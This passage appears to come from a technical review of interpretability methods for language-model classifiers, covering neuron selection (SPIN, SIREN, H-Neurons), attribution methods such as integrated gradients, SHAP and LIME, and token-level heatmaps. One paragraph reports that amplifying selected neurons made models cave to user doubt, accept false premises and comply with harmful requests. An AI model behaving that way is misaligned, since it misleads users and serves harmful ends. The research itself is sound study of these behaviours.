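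One experiment changed 50 neurons from layer 2 of BERT, chosen by the difference of means, to make the model produce the right word with the wrong gender. The change made 49% of BERT's predictions wrong, and 37% of all predictions had the intended error. Setting the same neurons to zero made only 1% of predictions wrong, and none of them had this error.

Together, the 1% and 49% results show that these neurons can influence the word's gender and that BERT can do without them. They don't show whether BERT normally relies on them. The 1% is compatible with BERT using the neurons, because if a later step takes the larger of two copies of a signal, deleting one copy changes nothing even though the step uses both. The 49% isn't evidence of normal use, because a shift of eight times the usual difference can push a neuron far outside its normal range.

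The bell-shaped method chose the best small sets of neurons for reading a property but was usually the worst for changing it. In the last layer, changing 110 neurons chosen by this method produced the intended gender error in 16% of predictions. The difference of means produced the error in 35% of predictions with 60 neurons, and probe weights produced it in 26% with 130. Of these three methods, the difference of means was usually the best guide to which neurons BERT uses.

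### Neurons associated with hallucination

The search for hallucination neurons in *H-Neurons* resembles SPIN's selection, since it also trains an L1 logistic regression on feed-forward neurons. But its inputs aren't raw activations. For neuron j at one token, the input is

cⱼ = ‖hⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

where hⱼ is the vector that the neuron adds to the hidden state, h is the block's whole output, and the bars denote a vector's length. A neuron with no outgoing weights always has cⱼ = 0, so the classifier could never select it. This is a useful safeguard that SPIN lacks, although it shows only that a neuron writes something, not that later layers use it.

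The researchers collected 1,000 trivia questions that a model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. In five of the six models they tested, fewer than 0.02% of the neurons were enough to build the classifier. On new trivia questions, it was 83.6% accurate for Gemma-3-27B, compared with 65.2% for a classifier built on the same number of random neurons. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 70.1% and 56.1%. The only case where the selected neurons did worse than random ones was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about things that don't exist, with 43.1% accuracy compared with 50.6%.

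The researchers then multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 while the models answered other kinds of prompt. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers when a user expressed doubt, and comply with harmful requests. The average slope of compliance was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit, compliance rose by roughly seven to nine points over the whole range. The researchers conclude that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply, so the label used to select them was too narrow.

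The random neurons were a baseline for detection, but not for this scaling experiment. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, added random neurons from the same layers as a baseline for changing behaviour. Their slightly different selection procedure chose nine of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Setting these to zero lowered the model's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while setting random neurons to zero lowered it to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large. Cavus and colleagues call the effect statistically significant, but their test compares the altered model with the unaltered one, not with the random baseline.

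The direction of the effect is also odd, since suppressing neurons that cause hallucinations might be expected to improve accuracy. One possible reason is that Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. If the neurons promote compliance, suppressing them could make the model refuse more often.

Of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions, 19 had a close substitute, meaning an unselected neuron whose values correlated with theirs above 0.7. No neuron appeared in all three selections. The classifiers detect hallucinations well, but the selected neurons don't identify a unique place in the network where hallucination happens.

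### Neurons for programming languages

Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) found much larger effects in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*. They looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for one programming language, and scored each neuron by the size of its activation times the size of a gradient. The gradient measures how much the language model's own prediction loss changes when the activation changes slightly. A neuron with no outgoing weights has a gradient of zero, so its score is zero.

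With the selected neurons set to zero, the model had three attempts at each programming problem. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved, and includes an older method that selects neurons only by how often they are active in each language.

| Neurons set to zero | Number | Go | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.76 | 46.34 | 40.85 |
| Go, activity only | 1,260 | 33.86 | 47.04 | 48.28 |
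| Go, activation × gradient | 315 | 4.27 | 44.51 | 43.90 |
| Random | 315 | 32.93 | 48.17 | 42.68 |
| Python, activation × gradient | 4,656 | 26.83 | 7.93 | 9.15 |
| Random | 4,656 | 31.10 | 37.80 | 37.20 |

Removing 315 neurons, or 0.023% of the total, nearly eliminated the model's ability to write Go but hardly affected its ability to write Python. Removing four times as many neurons that were merely active on Go lowered the Go score by less than a point. This is the clearest evidence here that a neuron's activity can indicate which language a text is in even when the model barely needs that neuron to write the language.

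The Python neurons were less specific, because removing them hurt performance on JavaScript almost as much as on Python. Removing random neurons also lowered the Python score by 8.5 points, which shows why large sets need a random baseline.

These results show that small sets of neurons can be essential to a language model. But Yin and colleagues selected neurons by their influence on the model's own predictions, while SPIN selects them by probe weight, so the results don't show that SPIN's neurons are essential to the model.

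### When the difference matters

The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to sort reviews, because the classifier is equally accurate whether or not GPT2-XL uses the neurons' values to generate text. An engineer who wants to know why the classifier mislabelled a review also needs only the classifier's own contributions. Even the neuron with no outgoing weights would be a correct part of that explanation.

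This distinction matters much more when people treat the classifier as evidence about the language model. For example, SIREN detects harmful prompts from what Jiao and colleagues call "safety neurons". Its accuracy shows that the model's internal activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts. It doesn't show that the model refuses harmful requests because of these neurons, or that it will refuse any request that activates them, since a model could encode the harmfulness of a request and answer it anyway. Madsen and colleagues make the same point about probes in general, and give it as one reason to build concepts into a model's own computation.

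SPIN records GPT2-XL's values without altering them, so its results can't show whether the model uses the selected neurons. Researchers could test this with the 48-neuron version by having GPT2-XL continue unfinished reviews while they moved the 48 neurons towards their average values for positive reviews, staying within the normal range. They would then do the same with 48 random neurons from the same layers. If only the selected neurons made the continuations more positive, that would be good evidence that they influence what the model writes. Radford and colleagues got a result of this kind with their single sentiment neuron.

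## Attribution methods compared with reading a linear rule

Attribution methods divide the credit for a classifier's output among its inputs. Researchers developed them mainly for networks that nobody can read directly, so they are the usual alternative to building a classifier with a readable rule. On a linear rule, the best-known methods mostly return the rule's own terms, so applying them to the selected neurons adds little. They are more useful for explaining how the words of a review produced the neurons' values, which the rule can't explain.

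### Four ways of dividing credit

The simplest method uses the gradient, ∂F/∂xⱼ, which is the rate at which the output F changes as input xⱼ changes. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the input's value:

xⱼ × ∂F/∂xⱼ

Gradient times input estimates how much the output would fall if xⱼ went to zero and the gradient stayed constant. The estimate can be badly wrong when the function has a flat part. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

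They introduced integrated gradients to fix this. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input r to the actual input x:

(xⱼ − rⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xⱼ(r + t(x − r)) dt

Integrated gradients measures how much each input contributed to the change in output between the reference r and the actual input x. In the example, the reference is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line between them and 0 on the second half, so it averages 0.5. The input's credit is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in output. The credits always add up to F(x) − F(r), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the average from 20 to 300 points on the line.

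SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the classifier's average output and reveals the inputs one at a time. An input's credit is the change in the expected output when its value is revealed, averaged over every possible order:

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S ranges over the sets of inputs that leave out j, and v(S) is the expected output when only the values in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. The formula comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP credits add up to the difference between the output and the average output.

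LIME works on the words of a text. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe in *Why Should I Trust You?*, it deletes words at random, records the classifier's score for each altered version, and fits a short linear model to the scores:

minimise Σᵤ π(u) (F(u) − g(u))²

In this formula, u is an altered version of the text, g is a linear model whose inputs indicate which words remain, and π(u) is larger for versions closer to the original. A cap on the number of words keeps g short. The weights of g show which words' presence best accounts for the classifier's score across the altered versions.

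### The same methods on a linear rule

In a linear rule, the gradient for neuron j is its weight wⱼ, whatever the values of the neurons. Averaging a constant doesn't change it, so integrated gradients gives

wⱼ × (xⱼ − rⱼ)

Gradient times input gives the same result with a reference of zero. SHAP gives it with the neuron's average value as the reference, if the calculation treats the neurons as independent. Revealing a neuron's value then changes the expected logit by the same amount in every order, so SHAP's averaging over orders has no effect. A reader who has the weights, the values and a reference can work out all of these attributions by hand. Lundberg and Lee would probably agree that this makes the methods unnecessary here, since they write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

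The same is true if the starting point is a reference text instead of reference values for the neurons. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) extends integrated gradients to units inside a network by following each unit's value as the input moves along the path. If the last step is a linear rule, each neuron's weight stays constant along the path, so its credit is that weight times the difference between its values on the review and the reference text, however complicated the network is.

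The choice of reference still matters, as it did for the small classifier earlier. Suppose a rule has weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, and both neurons have a value of 1. The logit is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The table shows how this logit is divided up under each of three references, using invented averages.

| Reference | Neuron values | Logit at the reference | Credit to neuron 1 | Credit to neuron 2 |
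|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | −0.5 | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Average review | (0.4, 1.5) | −1.2 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Average positive review | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.3 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

Every row adds up to 0.5, but neuron 2's contribution changes sign twice because each row uses a different reference. The second row compares this review with a typical one, and part of the reason this review scored higher is that neuron 2 is less active than usual. The third row compares it with a typical positive review, in which neuron 2 is even less active. A report that "neuron 2 contributed +0.5" therefore means very little unless it also gives the reference.

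(The formula that Lundberg and Lee print for linear models gives the bias as the starting point for adding up the credits. The starting point should be the average logit, which is −1.2 here. Starting from the bias would give a total of −0.5 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.2 instead of 0.5.)

SHAP can differ from the rule if it accounts for correlations between neurons, as Lundberg and Lee's original definition does. They assume independence only to make the calculation easier. Suppose neuron 2 is an exact copy of neuron 1 and the rule gives it a weight of zero, so the logit is 2x₁ − 0.5. Learning either neuron's value then reveals the other's, so whichever comes first in the order gets all the credit. Averaged over both orders, each neuron gets half of 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2, or 0.6, even though the rule ignores neuron 2. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues found that when two neurons have correlated noise, one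 neuron's credit can also depend on the other's value. Such scores contain information about the data that the weights don't, but they describe the rule less well.

LIME also comes close to the weights on a linear model, though its settings can distort the result. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses a version for tables of numbers. It proves that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the gradient, and shows that a poor choice of settings can make an important input disappear from the explanation. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) studies linear models whose inputs are word frequencies, adjusted so that rare words count more. LIME's coefficient for a word was about 1.36 times the product of the word's weight and its value. The extra 36% arises because deleting some words raises the values of those that remain. LIME needs thousands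 of altered texts to approximate this product, which a reader could calculate directly.

With a linear rule and a shared reference, integrated gradients and Shapley methods can't disagree about how much credit each neuron gets. They can disagree about SIREN, whose final step is a multilayer perceptron. Suppose its logit were the smaller of two neuron values, which a small ReLU network can compute. If the neurons go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the logit rises from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that for this function, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first neuron, while a Shapley method gives each neuron half. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer.

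### From neurons back to words

A person who reads "neuron 1: +1.2" still doesn't know which words in the review caused that value. To find out, they have to explain the language model as well as the rule, and attribution methods are designed for networks like this. Wong and colleagues used one such method, LIME, to look for the words that affected each selected feature of their toxicity classifiers.

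The linear rule makes this step easier to organise. Integrated gradients is linear, meaning that the attributions for a weighted sum are the weighted sum of the attributions, so an analyst can divide each neuron's value among the words first and apply the rule's weights afterwards. Here is an invented result for the rule above, using a reference text on which both neurons are zero.

| Word | Share of neuron 1's value | Share of neuron 2's value | Contribution to the logit |
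|---|---|---|---|
| loved | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = +1.7 |
| drags | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 × 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.7 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |

Adding the bias gives the logit of 0.5. The table shows which words mattered and through which neurons. This two-step calculation doesn't work for a perceptron, because the effect of one neuron can depend on the others. However, only the multiplication in the last column is as reliable as the rule, because the shares for the same review could change with a different attribution method or reference.

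Choosing a reference is also harder for text than for neurons. Sundararajan and colleagues replace every word's vector with zeros. They concede that this isn't a valid input to a text network, but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. Most points on the line between the zeros and the review aren't texts either, so the method averages gradients over inputs that weren't in the network's training data.

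### Does the explanation depend on the network?

One of the best-known objections to attribution comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map is an attribution shown as a picture, with the important pixels highlighted. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues compared explanations of a trained network before and after replacing its weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the top. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so an explanation that hardly changes when they are randomized is of little use for finding faults in the network.

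Gradient times input has trouble with a related test, in which the network is trained on randomised data. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), the method's map for a picture of the digit 3 still clearly showed the 3, although the network should not have learned what a 3 looks like. The likely reason is the multiplication by the input. Background pixels with a value of zero get zero credit whatever the weights are, so the outline of the digit appears automatically. Viewers could easily mistake this outline for evidence that the network had recognised the shape.

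*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports better results for methods that leave the gradients unmodified. The maps from every such method tested changed when the model's weights were randomized. For integrated gradients on an image network, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to nearly zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

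Defenders of attribution have also questioned the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes versions in which each picture contained several objects but only one determined the label. Plain gradients highlighted the right object and gave clearly different maps for a random network. So did guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient as it passes back through each ReLU. Whether a method passes can therefore depend on the pictures, so a failure on pictures of single objects isn't conclusive.

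Even a clear pass on the randomisation test would be fairly weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because an explanation can depend on the model's weights and still be wrong. A linear rule passes automatically because its weights are the explanation. The test would be informative for a whole SPIN classifier, though. Randomising GPT2-XL's layers while keeping the final rule would leave the rule's 48 weights unchanged, even though the neurons would no longer track anything useful.

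### Texts with words missing

Many attribution methods estimate a word's importance by removing it. This creates text unlike anything the classifier has seen, so a drop in the score could come from the missing word or from the strangeness of the remaining text. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this problem for images, and note that it matters less for linear and logistic models because their simplicity prevents odd interactions. This reasoning applies to changing the neurons' values in a SPIN rule, but not to deleting words, because the altered text has to go through the language model first.

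LIME deletes about half of a text's distinct words on average. Mardaoui and Garreau explain that it picks the number of distinct words to remove at random, with every number from one to all of them equally likely. "The plot drags, but I loved it" might become "plot but it". The weighting π is supposed to reduce the influence of such fragments, but by Mardaoui and Garreau's formula, a version missing half its distinct words still counts about half as much as the full text at the default setting.

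The bandwidth can change the sign of a word's effect. In one of their examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

Training can make text with missing words a usual input for a language model. Madsen and colleagues trained their model, Steerling-8B, to restore masked tokens, and varied the share of masked tokens from none to all, so a fully masked text is a natural reference. This works well for the language model's own predictions. But a neuron-selection classifier built on Steerling-8B would normally learn its rule from complete reviews, so researchers would have to train it on partly masked ones too.

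### The impossibility theorems

Integrated gradients and SHAP have mathematical guarantees, which is a large part of their appeal. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these guarantees don't help with some of the questions people most want to answer. Their theorem covers complete and linear methods, including these two. For reasonably flexible models such as neural networks, no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower the output.

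A case with one input shows why. Let the reference be 0 and the actual value 1, and compare two functions:

F(x) = x

G(x) = 4 ReLU(x) − 6 ReLU(x − 0.5)

F and G are both 0 at the reference and 1 at the actual value, so any complete method must give x a credit of exactly 1 in both cases. But at x = 1, F is rising with a slope of 1, while G is falling with a slope of −2 after peaking at 2 when x = 0.5. A user who saw "+1" and raised x to 1.1 would increase F to 1.1 but reduce G to 0.8. The plain gradient, which has no completeness guarantee, would give the right direction for both.

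A credit of zero is just as ambiguous, because the output may still depend on the input. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials in which researchers inferred from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images, so the problem isn't limited to invented functions.

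The theorem has two limits that matter for text classifiers. It concerns guarantees for a whole class of models, and a particular trained network may behave much better than the worst member of its class. It also assumes that inputs can take more than a few values. This assumption fits neuron values and word vectors, but the theorem doesn't directly cover methods whose inputs are only "word present" or "word absent".

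Linear models are an explicit exception, because a reader who knows that the function is linear can't confuse it with another function. The exception doesn't cover SIREN's perceptron, because G is a small ReLU network.

### Explanations of functions already known to be simple

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) study what a person learns about a model from an explanation of one prediction. Their result explains why linear rules are such a favourable case. They start with all the functions the model could be, given what the person knows about it, and keep those that agree with the prediction. Then they keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is uninformative if the remaining functions can still produce every pattern of predictions on a random sample of other cases that was possible before this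 second step.

For a linear function, the gradient is as informative as possible. A person who knows the prediction at one point and all the slopes can work out the prediction everywhere else. But this depends entirely on knowing that the function is linear. Consider

F(x) = 2x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The function 2x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from 2x by more than 0.01, so the two would look identical on a graph. Yet its slope is 2 + 10 cos(1000x), which ranges from −8 to 12. Someone who can't rule out such wiggles can't use the slope at one point to infer anything about the predictions elsewhere. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are fully uninformative for functions like this.

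They prove similar results for SHAP. It is informative for decision trees with a known maximum depth but not for trees of unlimited depth, even if any finite number of other cases are also explained. They conclude that, in general, these methods become informative when the person also knows that the function is simple, for example that its slope can change only so quickly.

A SPIN classifier applies a linear rule to selected neurons. Because readers know the rule is linear, they can learn everything about it from its weights. They have no comparable knowledge of how the neurons' values depend on the text. A limit on how sharply those values can change with the text would make explanations of that dependence more trustworthy, but the SPIN paper doesn't provide one.

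The definition is demanding because it covers only what a person can conclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues accept that an uninformative explanation can still be a useful heuristic for exploring data or debugging. They also limit their results to tables of numbers and leave text for future work. Their argument about wiggles seems likely to apply to word vectors, but they haven't proved that it does.

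### What attribution has been good for

The best argument for attribution is that it has found real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. The attribution method LIME showed that the classifier relied on message-header words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset and would probably have failed on other text.

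Sundararajan and colleagues found a fault in a chemistry network in a similar way. Integrated gradients gave identical credit to atoms bonded to different neighbours. When they investigated, they found that the network wasn't combining information about atoms and their bonds properly. In another network, which sorted questions by the type of answer they need, they noticed that the name "charles" had become a sign of a yes-or-no question.

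These successes are consistent with the impossibility results because nobody had to trust the attribution. People used it to decide where to look, and could then check it by counting how often "Posting" appeared in each group or by inspecting the chemistry network's design.

Defenders also argue from axioms, which are properties that any fair division of credit should have. The original claim that integrated gradients is the only method with certain properties turned out to have counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repairs the claim by giving four sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. This settles which method to use for someone who accepts the axioms. But completeness, which is usually among the properties people ask for, is also one of the two behind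 the failure in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, so a fair division of credit can still fail to predict what happens when an input changes.

Attribution also has an advantage over a SPIN rule because it can give its results in words. A list of six words from the review may be less exact than a sum over 9,000 neurons, but people can read the list and judge whether those words are good reasons.

### A limit that applies to both

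Reading the rule doesn't avoid every problem with attribution. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are strongly correlated. "Complete" is used differently here, to mean that the ranking orders every pair of inputs.

A ranking of neurons by importance can't always be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose neurons A and B are near-duplicates, and two equally accurate classifiers differ in which one they rely on more. A faithful ranking has to put A first for one classifier and B first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking can meet both requirements only by leaving A and B unranked, which makes it incomplete.

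L1-penalised models such as SPIN's probes can keep one of two near-duplicate neurons and give the other a score of zero, which makes the ratio between their scores infinite. Averaging scores over many training runs, or treating near-duplicates as tied, would give a more stable account of which neurons matter.

### The two approaches side by side

| | Reading the linear rule | Attribution to words |
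|---|---|---|
| Object explained | The step from selected neurons to the logit | The whole classifier, from text to logit |
| Exactness | Exact for any change to the neurons' values | Integrated gradients and SHAP credits add up exactly if fully computed, but may not predict the effect of a change; LIME is approximate |
| Units | Neurons, most of them unnamed | Words or tokens |
| Scope | The same weights for every text | One text at a time |
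| Added assumptions | A reference, if the reader wants contributions | A reference or a way of removing words, and other settings such as LIME's bandwidth |

For many practical questions, testing the model directly is better than using attributions or reading the rule. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. Someone who wonders whether "loved" decided the label can change the review to "The plot drags, but I liked it" and run the classifier again. This tests the network and the rule together, needs no reference input, and uses a sentence that a person might write. Each test answers only one question, so the rule and the attributions are still useful for deciding which changes to try.

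## Scoring single tokens with a classifier trained on whole texts

SPIN can also explain a prediction in terms of the text's words without an attribution method. Jiao and colleagues skip the pooling and apply the trained classifier to the neurons' values at each token. This gives each token its own logit, and they colour the token green if the classifier predicts "positive" and red if it predicts "negative". The token logits average to exactly the whole text's logit with mean pooling and a linear classifier, but generally not with maximum pooling or a perceptron. Even when the average is exact, a token's score doesn't measure the effect of that word, because the neurons' values at that token also depend on other words.

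### When the average is exact

Let xₜ be the values of the selected neurons at token t, in a text of T tokens. With mean pooling, a linear rule gives the text the logit

z = w · (x₁ + … + x_T)/T + b = (1/T) Σₜ (w · xₜ + b)

The two sides are equal because a weighted sum of averages is the average of the weighted sums, and the average of T copies of b is b. Each term on the right is one token's logit.

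Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, the bias is −0.5, and the text has three tokens.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Token 2 | 3 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Token 3 | 0 | 2 | −2.5 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Applying the rule to the mean values gives 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and so does averaging the three token logits.

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) uses the same identity on photographs to show which regions raised the score of a class. For language models, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* defines a mean-pooled linear probe as the average of its token scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this makes token-level heatmaps possible. The same paper describes attention pooling, which replaces the plain average with a learned weighted average. If the weights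 add up to 1 and the final rule is linear, the text's logit is the weighted average of the token logits, so a reader needs to know each token's weight as well as its score.

The identity holds for logits but not for probabilities. The three tokens above have probabilities of 0.18, 1.00 and 0.08, which average 0.42, while the text's probability is 0.62. Two of the three tokens would be red, so someone who counted red and green words would label the text negative, but the classifier labels it positive.

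The colours also depend on the bias. A token at which both neurons are zero adds nothing to the weighted sum, but the bias of −0.5 makes its logit negative, so it would be red. A large bias alone can give most of a review one colour.

### Maximum pooling and perceptrons

Maximum pooling takes each neuron's highest value separately. For the three tokens, this gives 3 for neuron 1 and 2 for neuron 2, so the text's logit is 6 − 2 − 0.5 = 3.5. This equals neither the mean of the token logits, which is still 0.5, nor the highest, which is 5.5. Token 1 has a logit of −1.5 but doesn't affect the text's logit, because it supplies neither maximum. The text's logit is exactly the sum of +6 from token 2, −2 from token 3, and the bias.

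Some probes take the maximum of the token scores instead, including one type listed in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). That would give 5.5 here, and a reader could identify the single token responsible. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) explains that taking the maximum for each dimension instead lets a classifier combine evidence from different tokens. This can help accuracy, but it can make the token scores very misleading. With weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5, the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a logit of −0.5. The pooled values are (1, 1), so the text's logit is +0.5, and the classifier labels the text positive even though every word in it would be red.

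The SPIN paper's only figure of token scores uses maximum pooling, with GPT2-XL and a classifier trained on IMDb. This is an odd choice, because mean pooling gave the best accuracy for that model and dataset and would have made the token scores average to the text's logit. Maximum pooling is also a problem because the classifier was trained on each neuron's highest value over a whole review, and a single token rarely has all the neurons near their highest values at once. The values at one token are therefore often much lower than those in the training data.

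The identity also fails for a perceptron. Suppose the logit is ReLU(A − B) − 0.5, where A and B are the two neurons in the table. The token logits are −0.5, 2.5 and −0.5, which average 0.5. But both neurons have a mean value of 1, so the text's logit is −0.5. The average token logit and the text's logit have opposite signs, so they correspond to different labels.

SIREN uses mean pooling followed by a perceptron. Jiao and colleagues claim that it transfers to "token-level attribution" because its input is an average over tokens. But the perceptron's output for an average isn't the average of its outputs for the individual tokens. The paper's evidence is two word clouds of the 250 safest and 250 most harmful tokens in the test data. These can't show whether the scores explain SIREN's decision on any particular text.

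Experiments can partly settle whether a rule trained on one kind of input works on single tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a test of truthfulness and sentiment probes trained on the last token of each text. Scoring every token with these probes and keeping the highest score did worse than scoring only the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC on truthfulness. Probes trained on averages, which is closer to what SPIN does, also never beat the last-token method when used this way. These comparisons test whether the highest token score identifies the right texts, so they are only indirect evidence about heatmaps, but they are a reason to check the token scores before relying on them.

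### How much of a token's vector comes from its own word

Each layer's attention step adds information from other tokens, so a heatmap's colour on a word can wrongly suggest that the word itself caused the score. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measures how much of this mixing happens in BERT. It calculates how strongly each hidden state responds to small changes in each input token's vector, then expresses each response as a share of that hidden state's total.

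After the first layer, a token's own word accounted for a median of 30.6% of the influence on its hidden state. This fell to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. The word was usually still the largest single influence, but in the last two layers it wasn't for 30% of tokens. Most of the other influence came from nearby words.

A hidden state can still show which word it belongs to, even when most of its content depends on other words. Brunner and colleagues identified 93% of the input tokens from the last layer's hidden states, using a linear map and a search for the closest token in the same text.

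*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) is compatible with this result, although it seems to point the other way. It reports that context makes up considerably less than half of what a token's vector receives in the attention step, because most of the incoming vector passes through unchanged. But this describes one layer at a time, and mixing accumulates across layers. If each layer kept 80% from the token itself and the shares multiplied, about 7% would be left after twelve layers.

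In a left-to-right model, a word's context comes only from the words before it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* shows how this affects words such as "fail" and "doubt" in "You never fail. Don't doubt it." In the first layers of GPT2-small, these words look negative along the sentiment direction, but by layer 10 they look positive. With a direction found by logistic regression, this reversal happened in all 27 examples of negation. SPIN joins neurons from many layers, so its score for "doubt" may combine a negative value from early layers with a positive one from later layers.

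Sentiment can also build up on tokens that have no sentiment of their own. The same researchers took film reviews that a larger model, Pythia-2.8b, had classified correctly, and removed the sentiment direction from the model's hidden states. Removing it at every token lowered accuracy by 38 points, and removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18. A comma can therefore get a strongly positive score that reflects the phrase before it. A heatmap that highlights the comma would correctly show where the information is stored, but a reader might think the classifier had learned a spurious rule about punctuation.

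### Scoring, deleting and attributing "not"

The table shows invented token logits for the sentence "The film was not good", with and without "not". The classifier is a linear rule with mean pooling on a left-to-right model.

| | The | film | was | not | good | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "not" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −3.0 | −0.7 |
| Without "not" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | 3.7 | 1.0 |

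The classifier gives "not" a logit of −0.8. The text has five tokens, so "not" contributes −0.16 to its logit. Most of the negative score comes from "good", whose vector now contains the negation.

Deleting "not" raises the text's logit from −0.7 to 1.0, so by this measure the word lowered the logit by 1.7, about ten times its share in the heatmap. The first three tokens keep their scores because they come before the change. In BERT, deleting "not" could change all three scores.

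An attribution method such as integrated gradients would also count the influence that "not" has through the vector of "good". Relative to a reference text whose logit is 0, it might assign −1.5 to "not" and +0.8 to "good", for a total of −0.7. All three sets of numbers can be right, because the token scores show where the rule's evidence appears, while deletion and attribution try to measure how much each word contributed to it.

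The last token of a left-to-right model is an exception, because no later vector depends on it. Deleting it just removes one score from the average. The effect of the last word on the text's logit is therefore exactly

(its score − the average score of the other tokens) / T

For "good", this is (−3.0 + 0.125)/5, or about −0.58. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) confirms on real activations that when two texts differ only at the final token, the difference between their averages is the difference at that token divided by the number of tokens. The median IMDb text had about 195 tokens, so a change of 10 in the last token's logit would move the text's logit by about 0.05.

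### Changing sentiment in SPIN's example

The text in SPIN's figure includes the phrase "couldn't find myself agreeing more with". Jiao and colleagues report that the predicted sentiment flips several times over this phrase, which they consider correct because a left-to-right model's values are "cumulative". That seems reasonable, since a reader who stops at "couldn't find myself agreeing" would expect disagreement, and the next word, "more", turns the phrase into strong agreement. A green "more" would then mean that the text so far sounds positive, even though "more" isn't a positive word.

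But if each token's score is a judgement of the text so far, it doesn't measure that token's contribution to the final decision. Under mean pooling, the negative scores before "more" would still count towards the text's logit even though the phrase turns out to be praise. Under the maximum pooling used in the figure, they would count only where one of those tokens supplied a neuron's highest value. The colours may be a good guide to how the language model's interpretation changes through the sentence, but they don't show how the classifier reached its label.

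Jiao and colleagues also find that token scores change more clearly at words such as "despite" and "nonetheless" with their method than with a baseline that uses only the last layer. They give no accuracy figures for the token scores, so the only evidence is how plausible the colours look in one passage. BERT shouldn't be expected to show the same pattern, because its vector at "agreeing" can already include information about "more".

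### Scoring the text so far

SIREN has a more natural way to follow a text as a language model writes it. It averages each selected neuron over all the tokens so far and gives the result to the perceptron. For neuron values x₁, x₂ and so on, the input at token t is

(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₜ)/t

The difference from scoring a single token is easiest to see with the linear rule and three tokens from earlier.

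| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the token alone | −1.5 | 5.5 | −2.5 |
| Score of the text so far | −1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

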